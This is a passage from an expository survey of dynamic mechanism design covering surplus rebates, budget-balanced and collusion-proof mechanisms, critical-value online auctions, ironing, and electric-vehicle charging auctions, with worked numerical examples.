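Cavallo proves that if any type is possible, the pivot mechanism collects at least as much as any other mechanism that is efficient, periodic ex post incentive compatible and attractive enough that agents stay in every period. All such mechanisms are dynamic Groves mechanisms, which differ only in $\Phi_i$, the charge that does not depend on agent $i$'s type. An agent with no use for the resource adds nothing to the total, so it would expect a loss if $\Phi_i$ were higher than $V^*(\theta_{-i})$, which is the charge the pivot mechanism sets.

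### Returning part of the surplus

The operator cannot divide the money equally among the bidders, because Z's price depends on what X and Y report. Y could exaggerate its prospects to raise that price and collect a third of the increase.

Cavallo's solution gives each of the $n$ agents a share of the money the operator would have collected without that agent. Let $W(\theta_{-i})$ be the expected discounted revenue of the pivot mechanism if agent $i$ were absent. Over time, agent $i$ receives rebates worth $W(\theta_{-i})/n$, an amount its own reports cannot change.

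Without Z, Y would try the object first and pay 7, then keep paying 7 in every period if the news was good. With a discount factor of 0.9, this revenue is worth 7 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 70 = 38.5, so Z's rebates must be worth a third of that, or 12.83. While Z has the object, X and Y learn nothing, so their plan does not advance, and the operator pays Z only the interest on 12.83, which is 1.28 per period. If someone else held the object, the plan would advance, and Z would receive a third of that period's revenue in the world without Z. The rebates are worth 12.83 either way, so Z gains nothing by changing who holds the object.

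X receives a third of what Z would pay if Y were Z's only rival, or 5 / 3 = 1.67 per period. Y receives a third of what Z would pay if X were Z's only rival, or 7 / 3 = 2.33. The operator returns 5.28 of the 8.15 it collects, which raises the bidders' share of the total value from 14% to 70%.

Cavallo simulated groups of three to ten agents who learn how often an item works for them by using it. On average, the agents kept about 10–20% of the value under the pivot mechanism and the vast majority of it with rebates. Rebates are larger when agents are alike, because removing one changes the price very little. With four agents whose types came from a normal distribution, the agents kept about 95% of the value with rebates.

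The mechanism keeps the pivot mechanism's honesty and participation guarantees and never runs a deficit. It violates efficient exit, since an agent may receive rebates after it has stopped affecting decisions, but Cavallo considers this harmless because such an agent only has money to collect. More seriously, the rebates work only for bandit problems, where the operator knows in advance that agents without the object gain and learn nothing. In a static problem where any type is possible, only the pivot rule combines all these properties, so the operator cannot return any money.

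### Paying agents for the change their reports make

A group that shares a resource without an outside owner may want payments that add up to exactly zero. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2007; final version 2013) shows how to achieve this.

The construction starts from the team mechanism, which pays each agent the total value the other agents receive. These payments also give agents a reason to make the right hidden choices, such as how much to invest. However, with $n$ agents, the operator pays out $n-1$ times the total value.

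In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to avoid this cost in static problems. Their AGV mechanism pays each agent the effect of its report on the others, averaged over the types they might have. This payment doesn't depend on what the others report, so they can fund it without changing their own incentives.

Athey and Segal use a trading example to show why this fails over time. In a version with round numbers, a seller of type $s$ can produce $x$ units at a cost of $x^2/(2s)$. The seller knows $s$, which averages 40. The buyer values each unit at 1 in the first period and at $v$ in the second. Between the periods, the buyer learns $v$, which is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The efficient quantities are $s$ in the first period and $sv$ in the second.

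Suppose $s$ is 60. The buyer sees 60 units arrive in the first period and works out the seller's type. In the second period, the AGV mechanism still charges the buyer the cost of an average seller, $40v^2/2$. A buyer with $v = 1$ who reports honestly gets 60 units for 20 and gains 40. If it reports 1.5, it gets 90 units for 45 and gains 45. But the seller's actual cost rises from 30 to 67.5, and the total gain from trade falls from 30 to 22.5.

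The operator could instead charge the buyer the seller's actual cost, based on the seller's first report. The buyer would then report honestly, but the seller receives the payment and could increase it by exaggerating that first report. A seller of type 60 would do best to report 90.

Athey and Segal's solution is to charge the buyer only for the change in the seller's expected cost. Before the buyer reports, a seller of type 60 can expect a second-period cost of 35:

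| Buyer's report | Seller's cost | Buyer pays seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | −27.5 |
| 1 | 30.0 | −5.0 |
| 1.5 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 35.0 | 0 |

If the seller had reported 90, every amount in the table would be 50% larger, but an honest buyer's payment would still average zero, so the seller can't profit from this payment by exaggerating. The buyer still faces the full cost of its own report. With $v = 1$, reporting 1.5 would bring it units worth 30 more but raise its payment by 37.5.

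In the general mechanism, let $G_i$ be the total value that agents other than $i$ can expect over the whole run. When agent $i$ reports in period $t$, it receives the resulting change:

$$\gamma_{i,t} = G_i(\hat\theta_{i,t}, \hat\theta_{-i,t-1}) - G_i(\hat\theta_{i,t-1}, \hat\theta_{-i,t-1}).$$

The other agents fund this payment in equal shares, so agent $i$'s net transfer is

$$y_{i,t} = \gamma_{i,t} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\gamma_{j,t}.$$

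These transfers always add up to zero. If the others are honest, the changes their news makes to the forecast average zero, so agent $i$ expects to contribute nothing to their payments, whatever it reports. The payments it receives add up, on average, to the others' final value minus the operator's first forecast of that value. The team mechanism pays the agent the others' final value, and subtracting the first forecast, which is a constant, leaves the agent's incentives the same.

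### What exact balance costs

This argument requires independent types and private values, meaning that no agent's payoff depends on another's information. An agent with some information about someone else's next report would know that the coming change does not average to zero, and might adjust its own report to profit from it. For the same reason, the balanced team mechanism is only Bayes-Nash incentive compatible, a weaker guarantee than the pivot mechanism's.

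Agents may also want to leave. In the trading example, the buyer's payment covers the difference between the seller's actual and expected cost, but not the expected cost of 35. A seller who has already received its first-period payment therefore loses 35 in the second period whatever the buyer reports, and would rather quit. Other payment schedules may keep this seller from quitting, but Athey and Segal acknowledge that there is no general remedy. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that in some static trading problems, no efficient mechanism with a balanced budget can make everyone willing to take part. Cavallo considers this a serious weakness, since agents may sign up at the start and then drop out when they learn more.

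Athey and Segal avoid the problem for patient agents who deal with each other indefinitely. If private information does not persist for too long, one report has only a limited effect on the others' expected value, so the payments are limited too. The value of continuing to cooperate, however, grows without limit as agents become more patient. Suppose cooperation brings an agent 1 per period and the agent never has to pay more than 20 at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation is worth only 9 and the agent might leave, but with a factor of 0.99 it is worth 99. The agents then don't need a court to enforce payments, because anyone who refuses to pay loses the future gains from cooperation.

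### Agents who coordinate their reports

All these results assume that each agent decides alone what to report. Liu (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, points out that agents who interact over time have more opportunities to collude.

Under the pivot rule, collusion can be as simple as a losing bidder reporting zero in exchange for part of the winner's savings. This costs the operator revenue but leaves the allocation efficient. Other agreements do more damage. In an example from Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, three agents decide on a joint project. Each independently gains 10 or loses 6 from it, with equal probability, so the project is worthwhile if at least two of them gain. Suppose agent 1 would lose 6 and agent 2 would gain 10. If both report 10, the project goes ahead whatever agent 3 reports:

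| Joint payoff of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 reports −6: honest | Agent 3 reports −6: both report 10 | Agent 3 reports 10: honest | Agent 3 reports 10: both report 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot rule | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Balanced team mechanism | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

In one example, a project would give agent 2 a gain of 10 and agents 1 and 3 a loss of 6 each, lowering total value by 2. If everyone reports honestly, the project is blocked and the pivot rule charges agent 1 a payment of 4, the project's net value to the other two. If agents 1 and 2 collude and each claims to gain 10, the project goes ahead and the rule charges them nothing. Their true combined gain is 4, so agent 2 can compensate agent 1 and leave them both better off.

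### How honesty can unravel

In *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Csóka (2021) argues that with three or more agents, the balanced team mechanism can fail even if no agents agree to collude. Blue, Red and Green face a project that would cost Green 6. Blue and Red would each gain 4 if the project suits them and 1 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if it suits both. At the start, the project has a 0.5 probability of suiting each of them. They report their current probabilities in the first round and whether the project suits them in the second.

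Red gains 4 from the project and Green loses 6, so together they lose 2. Blue therefore pays $2r(p'-p)$ when it raises its reported probability from $p$ to $p'$, where $r$ is the probability that Red last reported. When Blue lowers its report, it receives money at the same rate of $2r$ per unit of probability.

Suppose both report 0 in the first round. Each sells at a price of 1 and receives 0.5. In the second round, both report that the project suits them. Each one's price depends on the other's previous report, so it is now zero and they buy everything back for nothing. The project always goes ahead, and Green bears the cost.

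Red and Blue don't need an agreement to tell this lie. If Blue sees that Red has reported 0, it can claim in the second round that the project suits it. If Red's report was honest, the project won't happen and Blue's claim makes no difference. If Red was lying, the claim may bring Blue a project it wants. The claim is therefore never worse for Blue than honesty and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. Once Red expects Blue to reason this way, Red has a motive to report 0.

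Csóka constructs a more elaborate example in which removing weakly dominated strategies one after another leaves no efficient outcome. In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues find that the dynamic pivot mechanism can fail in the same way. According to Csóka's 2026 paper, this failure doesn't depend on the order of removal.

Athey and Segal's theorem still holds in these examples. Honesty is an equilibrium, so an agent who is certain that the others are honest gains nothing by lying. But a small doubt about their honesty can be enough to make the agent lie. The balanced mechanism doesn't have this weakness with two agents, which is why it works well in the trading example. In the static AGV mechanism, honest reporting also survives the elimination of dominated strategies whenever there is a single best decision for every combination of types. Csóka proves this but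 doesn't find it reassuring, because a tiny change in the agents' values can create a single best decision while barely changing their incentives to lie.

### Guaranteeing each agent's expected payoff

Csóka's remedy changes the balanced team mechanism in two ways. First, the operator processes reports one at a time and prices each using all the reports it already has, so nobody can trade at an outdated price. Second, each agent pays for its own gain from a report or is compensated for its own loss, whereas in the original mechanism the agents share the cost of each payment equally.

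If Blue's report raises Red's expected payoff by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Blue receives 10 under both mechanisms. Under the balanced team mechanism, Red and Green pay 5 each, even though the report harmed Green. Under the new rule, Red pays 15 and Green receives 5.

An honest agent is thus fully insured against what the others report. Its own news can still raise or lower its payoff, but these changes average zero. It can therefore count on the expected payoff it had at the start, $C_i$, even if everyone else conspires against it. These guarantees add up to $W^*$, the highest total value that the group can expect. If a coalition $S$ colludes while the others are honest, the most its members can get is

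$$W^* - \sum_{j\notin S} C_j = \sum_{i\in S} C_i,$$

which they could also have had by being honest.

The following table shows expected payoffs when Blue and Red use the joint lie described above. The operator processes Blue's report before Red's in each round:

| | Everyone honest | Joint lie under the balanced team mechanism | Joint lie under the new mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 2.75 | −1 |
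| Red | 1 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Green | −1.5 | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Under the new mechanism, Red's last report triggers the project, so Red pays Green 6 for the harm, and Blue pays Red 4 for Blue's supposed gain. Blue and Red together get 0.5 instead of the 2 they would have got by reporting honestly, so they bear the whole loss they cause. In the three-agent vote, the colluders' joint payoff falls by 1 whatever agent 3 reports.

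Other researchers have begun to study this kind of equilibrium. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) describes it as a significant strengthening of Nash equilibrium, which requires that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The four-author paper on the dynamic mechanism was still a working paper in July 2026.

### What the guarantee assumes

The operator has to know each agent's initial type, which in the example is the starting probability of 0.5. If Red's true probability is 0.2 instead, Red's expected payoff again depends on Blue's honesty. An honest Red can expect 0.7 if Blue first reports 0.5, but only 0.4 if Blue first reports 1.

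*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) calls this assumption critical and removes it by accepting lower guarantees. Agents first report their initial types, and each can then secure what it would get if everyone had the same prospects as itself. In one example, three agents compete for an item. One agent's value is uniformly distributed between 2 and 14, another's is uniformly distributed between 5 and 11, and the third's is exactly 8. Their guarantees are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, which add up to 9.5, while the efficient allocation is worth about 9.94 on average. The guarantees limit how much value strategic behaviour can destroy, but Csóka stresses that they don't imply agents will report honestly.

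The mechanism also requires that agents care only about their average payoff and that nobody have advance information about another agent's news. Unlike the balanced team mechanism, it allows others to know an agent's past types. But Csóka concedes that the exact result fails if new information is even slightly less than independent, which is much the same objection he raises against Athey and Segal.

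A guarantee is also not enough to make an agent willing to join. Green's guarantee is −1.5, so Green would rather stay out. If Blue and Red each paid Green a fixed 0.8, all three would have a small expected gain, but the operator can set such fees safely only because it knows the initial types.

In *Efficient Teamwork*, first released in 2006, Csóka lets candidates reveal their initial types through competing contract offers. The operator chooses among the offers and then directs the work, in both steps maximising its worst-case payoff. Csóka has proved this version efficient if there is perfect competition or if the candidates know each other's initial types. Otherwise, candidates may ask for more than they need, as bidders do in any auction where the winner pays its own bid, and the operator may not choose the best team.

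## Truthful mechanisms that need no forecast of demand

Most of the mechanisms described so far depend on a forecast that the operator and the agents both trust. An operator launching a new service has no past demand to forecast from, and agents may doubt any forecast it makes. Such an operator can still make honesty a dominant strategy, at least when each agent wants one thing and has one value for it, but it has to give up part of the total value that a well-informed operator could achieve.

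### Why charging the critical value works

Suppose each agent wants one unit, values it at $v$, and can use it in any period from its arrival $a$ to its departure $d$. As before, agents may report a later arrival or an earlier departure than the true one, but not an earlier arrival or a later departure. A policy is monotonic if an agent never loses its unit by reporting a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure while the other agents' reports stay the same. An agent's critical value $c(a,d)$ is the lowest value it can report and still win, given its window and the others' reports. The operator charges each winner its critical value and losers nothing.

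Under a monotonic policy, a narrower window never has a lower critical value:

$$c(a',d') \ge c(a,d) \quad\text{whenever}\quad a \le a' \le d' \le d.$$

Otherwise, some value between the two would win with the narrow window and lose with the wide one.

Suppose an agent reports the window $(a',d')$ and any value. If it wins, it pays $c(a',d')$, which does not depend on the value it reported and is at least $c(a,d)$. So no lie gets it a unit for less than $c(a,d)$. If it reports honestly, it gets the unit at exactly that price when $v$ is higher and pays nothing when $v$ is lower. This argument uses no probabilities and does not require the others to be honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy as long as agents cannot see and react to each other's bids.

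*Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) proves that a truthful auction must be monotonic if no winner pays more than its value and losers neither pay nor receive anything. Parkes shows that a deterministic auction of this kind must charge winners the critical value. An operator that pays losers has more freedom, as in the earlier example where it paid patient agents $100.

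A policy that uses lotteries can satisfy a weaker condition. Under such a policy, an honest agent's average gain is its probability of winning, added up over all values from zero to its own, and this sum must not shrink as the agent's window widens. In one of Parkes's examples, an impatient agent never wins with a value below 8, and its chance of winning rises evenly from there to certainty at 10. A patient agent's chance is a twentieth of its value, so at a value of 10 it wins only half the time. It still has no reason to pretend to be impatient, because it gains 2.5 on average by being honest and only 1 by lying.

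### The ice-cream auction with critical-value payments

Jane can now run her ice-cream stand without a forecast. Each hour she gives the cone to the highest bidder who does not have one yet, which computer scientists call a greedy rule. To find a winner's critical value, she replays the auction without that winner. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 takes the first cone with a bid of 80 and buyer 3 takes the second with 60. Buyer 1 was there for both hours, so it only had to beat the lower bid and pays 60. Without buyer 2, the winning bids are 100 and 60, so buyer 2 also pays 60.

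In the repeated second-price auction, buyer 1 saved 20 by bidding 61 or by coming an hour late. With either lie, it now gets the second cone for 60, the same price it pays for the first cone if it is honest. It also doesn't have to guess who will come in the second hour. If buyer 3 values a cone at 90, an honest buyer 1 still gets its cone and pays 80.

The greedy rule is monotonic: a customer who leaves without a cone would also have left without one after bidding less or staying for a shorter time. This is because customers do not affect who gets the other cones until they receive one themselves.

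However, ignoring the future can reduce the total value. Suppose a patient buyer values a cone at 100 and another buyer, who must leave after the first hour, values one at 99. Jane serves the patient buyer first, and the second cone melts. The total value is 100, but it would have been 199 if she had served the other buyer first.

Jane's rule never loses more than half of the best total value possible in hindsight, so it has a competitive ratio of 2. The proof pairs each customer served by the best allocation in hindsight with a customer Jane serves. If Jane serves the same customer, that customer is paired with themselves. If she doesn't, the customer was still waiting in the hour when the hindsight allocation would have served them, so Jane gave that hour's cone to someone who valued it at least as much, and the customer is paired with that person. Each of Jane's customers appears in at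 most two pairs, once with themselves and once with whoever would have had their cone. The best total in hindsight is therefore at most twice Jane's total.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the ratio stays the same with several units per period. They also adapt the rule to one-hour jobs that can start at any moment. The operator may interrupt a job, which must then start again from the beginning. To favour running jobs, the operator multiplies a job's value by $2^\delta$ once it has run for a fraction $\delta$ of the hour. A half-finished job worth 10 is therefore interrupted only for one worth more than 14.1. This auction guarantees at least a fifth of the best total value.

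These guarantees do not extend to revenue. Suppose three customers come in the first hour. Two can wait and value a cone at 100 and 90, while the third values one at 80 and cannot wait. The first two get the cones and pay nothing, because either could have had the second cone with any bid. A static VCG auction would charge each of them 80. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of the static VCG revenue if it always gives priority to the higher of two bidders who cannot wait.

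### Why no truthful auction can guarantee more than half

Suppose that a deterministic truthful auction guaranteed 53% of the best total value. Customer A values a cone at 11 and customer B values one at 10. If one of them must leave after the first hour, the auction has to serve both, because serving only one would yield at most 11/21, or 52%, of the best total value. It therefore gives the first cone to the customer who must leave. The price must be below that customer's value, because the auction would still have to serve the customer if that value were slightly lower.

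Now suppose that both A and B can wait, and that someone who values a cone at a million arrives in the second hour. The auction has to give the second cone to this person, so either A or B goes without. The one who goes without could have gained by claiming to be in a hurry and getting the first cone, so the auction is not truthful. If A's and B's values are closer together, the same argument rules out any guarantee above half.

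An operator who can assume honest reports may do better. In 2005, Hajiaghayi and colleagues reported a proof that no deterministic rule can have a ratio below about 1.618, but the best rule they knew of had a ratio of 2. Two years later, Parkes wrote that an algorithm achieves 1.618 but is not monotonic.

A rule that tries to do better than the greedy rule can reward lies. Suppose Jane serves a customer in a hurry first if their bid is at least 62% of the highest bid. A patient buyer who values a cone at 100 then has to wait behind a hurried one who values it at 70. If a buyer who values a cone at 200 arrives in the second hour, the patient buyer gets nothing, but would have gotten the first cone by claiming to be in a hurry too.

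As mentioned earlier, no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee any fixed share if customers can overstate how long they will stay. To prove this, Parkes considers a buyer who can stay for $M$ hours and would win a cone if it could stay only for the first. The auction must serve this buyer in the first hour, because otherwise a new customer might come every hour after that, each worth many times more than the last. The auction would have to serve them all, and the buyer would get no cone, though it could have won one by claiming it could stay only for the first hour.

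Patient buyers must also pay the same as hurried ones. If they paid less, a hurried buyer could claim to be patient and still get the cone in the first hour. Every patient buyer who wins therefore wins in the first hour, when Jane has only one cone. If $M$ patient buyers with nearly equal values arrive together, Jane serves one of them and lets $M-1$ cones melt.

### Selling an item that keeps

The seller of a single item that does not expire only has to decide when to sell it and to whom. Without an assumption about the order of the bids, no auction can guarantee a fixed share of the highest value. Parkes therefore assumes that the values can be arbitrary, but that they arrive in random order. The order is random, for example, if the values are independent draws from the same unknown distribution.

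The problem then resembles the secretary problem. An interviewer sees applicants in random order, has to hire or reject each one on the spot, and wants the best. The interviewer should reject a first fraction $x$ of the applicants and then hire the first who is better than everyone before. If the best applicant comes after a fraction $s$ of the others, the interviewer hires them only if the best of those earlier applicants was among the ones rejected automatically, which has probability $x/s$. The overall chance of hiring the best is

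$$\int_x^1 \frac{x}{s}\,ds = x \ln\frac{1}{x}.$$

This is highest at $x = 1/e$, or about 37%, where the chance of success is also 37%. With 10,000 applicants, the interviewer should reject the first 3,679.

A seller who copied this rule would use the first 37% of bids only to set a price, so early bidders would have a reason to wait, like the buyer in the earlier example who held back until period 5. The repaired auction from that example removes this reason. An early winner pays the second-highest bid of the observation phase, while a later winner pays the highest, so waiting never lowers the price.

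With many bidders, the repaired auction achieves on average at least $1/e$ of the highest value. Its revenue averages at least $1/e^2$, or about 14%, of the second-highest value, which is what an ordinary second-price auction would earn if all bidders were present at once. Parkes notes that no auction can guarantee more than $1/e$ of the highest value, even though a seller sees the actual bids while an interviewer sees only how applicants rank.

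*Truthful Secretaries with Budgets* (Eden, Feldman and Vardi, 2019) extends this approach to buyers who want as many units as they can afford. A lower price for early bidders is then not enough, because a buyer may accept a higher price later to get more units. The auction therefore charges each late bidder the price it would have paid if it had come early, and never sells it more units than it would have got then. The auction earns a constant fraction of the best possible revenue if no single buyer is too large a part of the market.

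If bids arrive in an unfavourable order, a seller can do better by keeping the right to cancel earlier reservations. Constantin (2009), in *Expressiveness and Optimization under Incentive Compatibility Constraints in Dynamic Auctions*, studies buyers who reserve goods such as advertising space in advance and need an immediate answer. The seller may later cancel a reservation if it pays the buyer a fee equal to the buyer's resulting loss. No fully truthful auction can match this auction's worst-case guarantee over all sequences of offers. Nobody can gain by bidding too little, and a bidder who would win with an honest bid cannot gain by changing it. But a bidder who would lose with an honest bid might gain by bidding too much and collecting the cancellation fee.

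### Two different items, one of which may never arrive

Uncertain supply can be harder to handle than uncertain demand. In *Truthful Multi-Parameter Auctions with Online Supply*, Devanur, Sivan and Syrgkanis (2018) consider two bidders who are present from the start and state their values for two different items. Each bidder can use only one item. The seller must allocate the first item before knowing whether the second will arrive, but may calculate all payments at the end.

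If a deterministic auction in this setting makes honesty a dominant strategy and never charges a bidder more than its value, it cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best total value, however small. The problem would have a simple solution if the items were identical, if the seller knew the supply, or if the bidders were certain to be honest.

Under the greedy rule, a bidder can gain by lying. Suppose bidder W needs only one item and values either at 10, while bidder V values the first at 11 and the second at 15. V gets the first item. The second would then add 10 for W but only 4 for V, so W gets it. If V instead claims to value the first item at only 9, W gets that item and V gets the second. V would have won the second item with any bid above zero, so its price has to be about zero, and V gains 15 instead of at most 11. The seller could prevent this lie by paying V at least 4 to take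 the first item, but a bidder with values of 9 and 1 would then lie to get the first item and the payment.

Truthful auctions do exist for this problem. Devanur and colleagues describe one in which the higher bidder for the first item gets it. The seller then offers the second item to each bidder at a price equal to the other's highest value, plus the amount, if any, by which the bidder's own value for the first item exceeds the other's. Suppose V's values are 2 and 100, and W's are 1 and 99. V gets the first item. The second is priced at 100 for both bidders, but it would add only 98 to V's total value and is worth only 99 to W, so neither buys it. The auction achieves a total value of 2 out of a possible 101, and larger values for the second item can make this share arbitrarily small.

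In the simplest case of the impossibility proof by Devanur and colleagues, the auction always hands out both items. To be truthful, it must ignore how much bidder W values the first item, even if that value is far greater than any other. If the value affected the allocation at all, there would be a point where a small change in it moved W from winning nothing to winning the second item, and W would lie about it. They conclude that a seller needs some randomness, either in the auction itself or in an assumption about values or arrivals.

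### Cancelling allocations that would reward a lie

An operator with a forecast can also make honesty a dominant strategy if it changes some of the decisions it would make from the forecast. Even the efficient policy is not always monotonic. Parkes and Duong (2007), in *An Ironing-Based Approach to Adaptive Online Mechanism Design in Single-Valued Domains*, give an example with three units. Agent 1 wants one unit for 5 and must leave today. Agent 2 wants two units for 500 and can wait. Tomorrow's agent will very probably want all three units for 1,000, but there is a small chance it will want just one for 5,000.

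The efficient policy keeps all three units for tomorrow. If the unlikely agent comes, it gets one unit and agent 2 gets the other two. If agent 2 had reported a value of 1,000, the operator would have had no reason to save the third unit, because two units for agent 2 would have been worth as much as three for the likely newcomer. The operator would have sold one unit to agent 1 today. When the unlikely agent came and took another, only one would have been left for agent 2, who wanted two, so agent 2 would have lost its units by reporting a higher value.

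Parkes and Duong fix this by checking each allocation before making it, which they call ironing. The operator works out what its policy would have done if the agent had reported a higher value or a longer stay. It makes the allocation only if the agent would have received it at least as early under every such report. Otherwise it cancels the allocation and leaves the units unused. In the example, agent 2 with a value of 500 would therefore get nothing when the unlikely agent arrives. Winners pay the critical value under the ironed policy.

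The forecast now influences only who gets what. If it is wrong, the operator makes worse decisions, but agents still have no reason to lie. The method requires that the operator's decisions not affect who arrives later, because otherwise the operator could not work out what would have happened after a different report. An operator that learns from bids must also wait until an agent has left before using that agent's report to update the forecast.

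Parkes and Duong tested the method in simulations of a café with five WiFi channels, 100 periods and up to ten new customers per period, each of whom wanted one to three channels for up to seven periods. The planning algorithm sampled 50 possible futures, found the best plan for each, and chose the decision that appeared in the most plans. Ironing cancelled fewer than 0.5% of allocations when it checked only for lies about value, and at most 0.8% when it also checked for lies about departure. Total value stayed within 0.1% of what the algorithm achieved without ironing.

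Cancellations rose to about 1% with five channels and 5% with two when the simulation included occasional bids of 56, eight times the usual maximum. When every customer wanted one channel for one period, the algorithm was already monotonic. Parkes and Duong did not check for lies about arrival or the number of channels, so the version they tested was not fully truthful, and adding those checks could lead to more cancellations.

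### Ironing when goods do not expire

Constantin and Parkes found that ironing can be far more wasteful for goods that can be held for later sale, such as theatre tickets. A sensible seller waits until a bidder is about to leave before deciding whether to serve them, because more bids may come in. But the seller cannot then check whether a bidder who leaves in period 5 would also have won by staying until period 6, because the bids for period 6 have not arrived. The seller therefore has to cancel every sale except those to bidders who have stayed as long as anyone can.

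Constantin's solution, NowWait, ignores the departure time a bidder reports. In each period it compares the value of serving the bidder now with the expected value of waiting, given the probability that a typical bidder will still be there in the next period. Lying about departure therefore has no effect, and ironing only has to deal with value, arrival and quantity.

The following results are averages over 200 simulated auctions of ten items. Two bidders arrived in each of five periods, and each bidder wanted up to five items. Each figure is a share of the highest total value possible in hindsight.

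| Method | Before ironing | After ironing |
|---|---|---|
| Serve bidders only when they are about to leave | 95.2% | 52.6% |
| NowWait | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Ignore departures and serve whoever wins in the most sampled futures | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| Best fixed price per item | 81.5% | 81.5% |

With NowWait, the seller lost about 4 percentage points by deciding earlier and another 2 through cancellations. These losses are much smaller than the worst-case guarantees allow, but the simulated seller knew the distribution of bids. When values were uniform instead of exponential, NowWait did no better than the simpler method in the third row.

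Constantin also tested NowWait in a case where the efficient policy is known. One item is for sale, and one bidder who cannot wait arrives in each period. With two bidders, NowWait charges the first bidder the second bidder's average value, which is the efficient posted price from the earlier section. With 32 bidders, it achieved 98% of the efficient policy's value.

### Charging electric cars

Owners of plug-in hybrids usually want several units of electricity and value the first ones most, because they are more likely to use those and can switch to petrol if the battery runs out. *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Gerding, Robu and colleagues, 2011) shows that no payments can make the greedy rule truthful when owners have such preferences.

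Suppose there is one unit of electricity per hour. Car 1 is there for two hours, and its owner values a first unit at 10 and a second at 4. Car 2 is there only in the first hour, and its owner values a unit at 5. Car 3 is there only in the second hour, and its owner values a unit at 2. The greedy rule gives both units to car 1. Car 1's owner has to outbid car 2 for one unit and car 3 for the other, so the two together must cost at least 7. A single unit can cost at most 2, because the owner could have won the second hour with any value above 2. The owner gains 8 from buying one unit for 2 but only 7 from buying both for 7, and will therefore understate the value of the second unit.

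The operator can restore the incentive to report honestly by leaving some electricity unused. It replays the auction without car 1, notes the lowest winning value in each hour, and sorts these values from lowest to highest. The sorted values, 2 and 5, are the prices of car 1's first and second units. Since the owner values a second unit at only 4, the operator cancels it. Car 3 can't have it either, because its owner would have to outbid car 1's 4. One of the two units goes unused, and the total value falls from 14 to 10. Gerding and colleagues note that the operator also has to leave half of the units unused in other constructed cases.

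Cancelling a unit when the car leaves wastes less than cancelling it immediately. Suppose that cars 1 and 3 stay for a third hour and nobody else comes. If the operator cancels immediately, the second hour's unit is lost, car 1 gets its second unit in the third hour, and car 3 gets nothing, for a total of 14. If the operator instead lets car 1 charge in the second hour, it can wait until car 1 leaves to decide whether to cancel. By then the price list is 0, 2 and 5, so car 1 may keep its second unit, and the third hour's unit goes to car 3, for a total of 16. However, if the price had not fallen, the operator would have had to discharge part of car 1's battery.

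Gerding and colleagues simulated days of charging with data from a public trial of 25 electric cars in the English Midlands. They valued each unit of electricity by the petrol it would save, and limited supply to the capacity that other household use left on the local network. Both versions of the mechanism achieved a higher total value than the best fixed price, found by testing prices in steps of a penny, but slightly less than a scheduling rule that assumes drivers report honestly.

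According to *New online mechanism for electric vehicle charging* (2011), a University of Southampton announcement, the mechanism allowed a neighbourhood of 200 homes to charge up to 40% more cars overnight. *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand* (Robu, Gerding and colleagues, 2013) found that a later, more general version let the network support 50% more cars than random allocation did at the same fuel cost. Random allocation is a weak baseline, however, and the advantage over a well-chosen fixed price is a better measure of the mechanism.

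Charging also suits the theory because the car has to be plugged in, so drivers cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they really do. They don't have to say when they will leave, since the greedy rule never uses their departure time. Drivers who want to book ahead need a different design, such as the one in *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025).

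## Approximate policies and learned demand

Even with a forecast, an operator often cannot compute the best policy. Parkes, Yanovsky and Singh (2004), in *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*, simulate a café with five WiFi channels over 50 periods. Up to five customers arrive in each period, each with one of three values and one of three lengths of stay. That allows 2,002 combinations of arrivals per period and about $10^{165}$ arrival histories. The operator only needs to know when each channel will be free, how many customers of each type are waiting and how much time is left. But in realistic problems, even this leaves too many states to solve for the value function exactly. The operator then has to use an approximate policy, which can give agents a new reason to lie.

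### When a lie corrects the operator's mistake

The earlier honesty proofs assume that the operator's policy maximizes expected total value. An approximate policy achieves less, so an agent may gain from a lie that corrects the operator's mistake.

In the earlier example, the small job is worth 6 and can run only today, while the large job is worth 10 and arrives tomorrow with probability 0.5. Holding the hour is worth 5, so the operator should run the small job. But if the operator estimates this value by averaging over three possible tomorrows drawn at random, the large job appears in at least two of them with probability 0.5. The estimate is then 6.67 or 10, and the operator turns the small job away.

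Under the delayed rule, the owner of the small job pays 5 on average if the job runs. An honest owner gets the hour half the time, for an expected gain of 0.5. An owner who reports 11 always gets the hour, for an expected gain of 1. The lie raises the expected total value from 5.5 to 6, and the owner keeps the whole increase.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the policy's expected total can fall short of $V^*$ in any state. If an agent is honest, the operator achieves at least the best total minus $\varepsilon$, and no lie can raise the total above the best. Parkes and colleagues conclude that under the delayed rule, no agent can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying if the others are honest and the forecast is correct. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the lie gains 0.5. A mechanism that limits the gain from lying in this way is called approximately incentive compatible.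 Agents may then be honest because finding a profitable lie would take more effort than it is worth.

The online rule happens to remove the temptation in this example. If the operator uses the same three draws both to decide and to set the payment, an owner who gets the hour pays the estimated value of holding it. That estimate may be wrong, but the owner's report cannot change it, so it works like a posted price.

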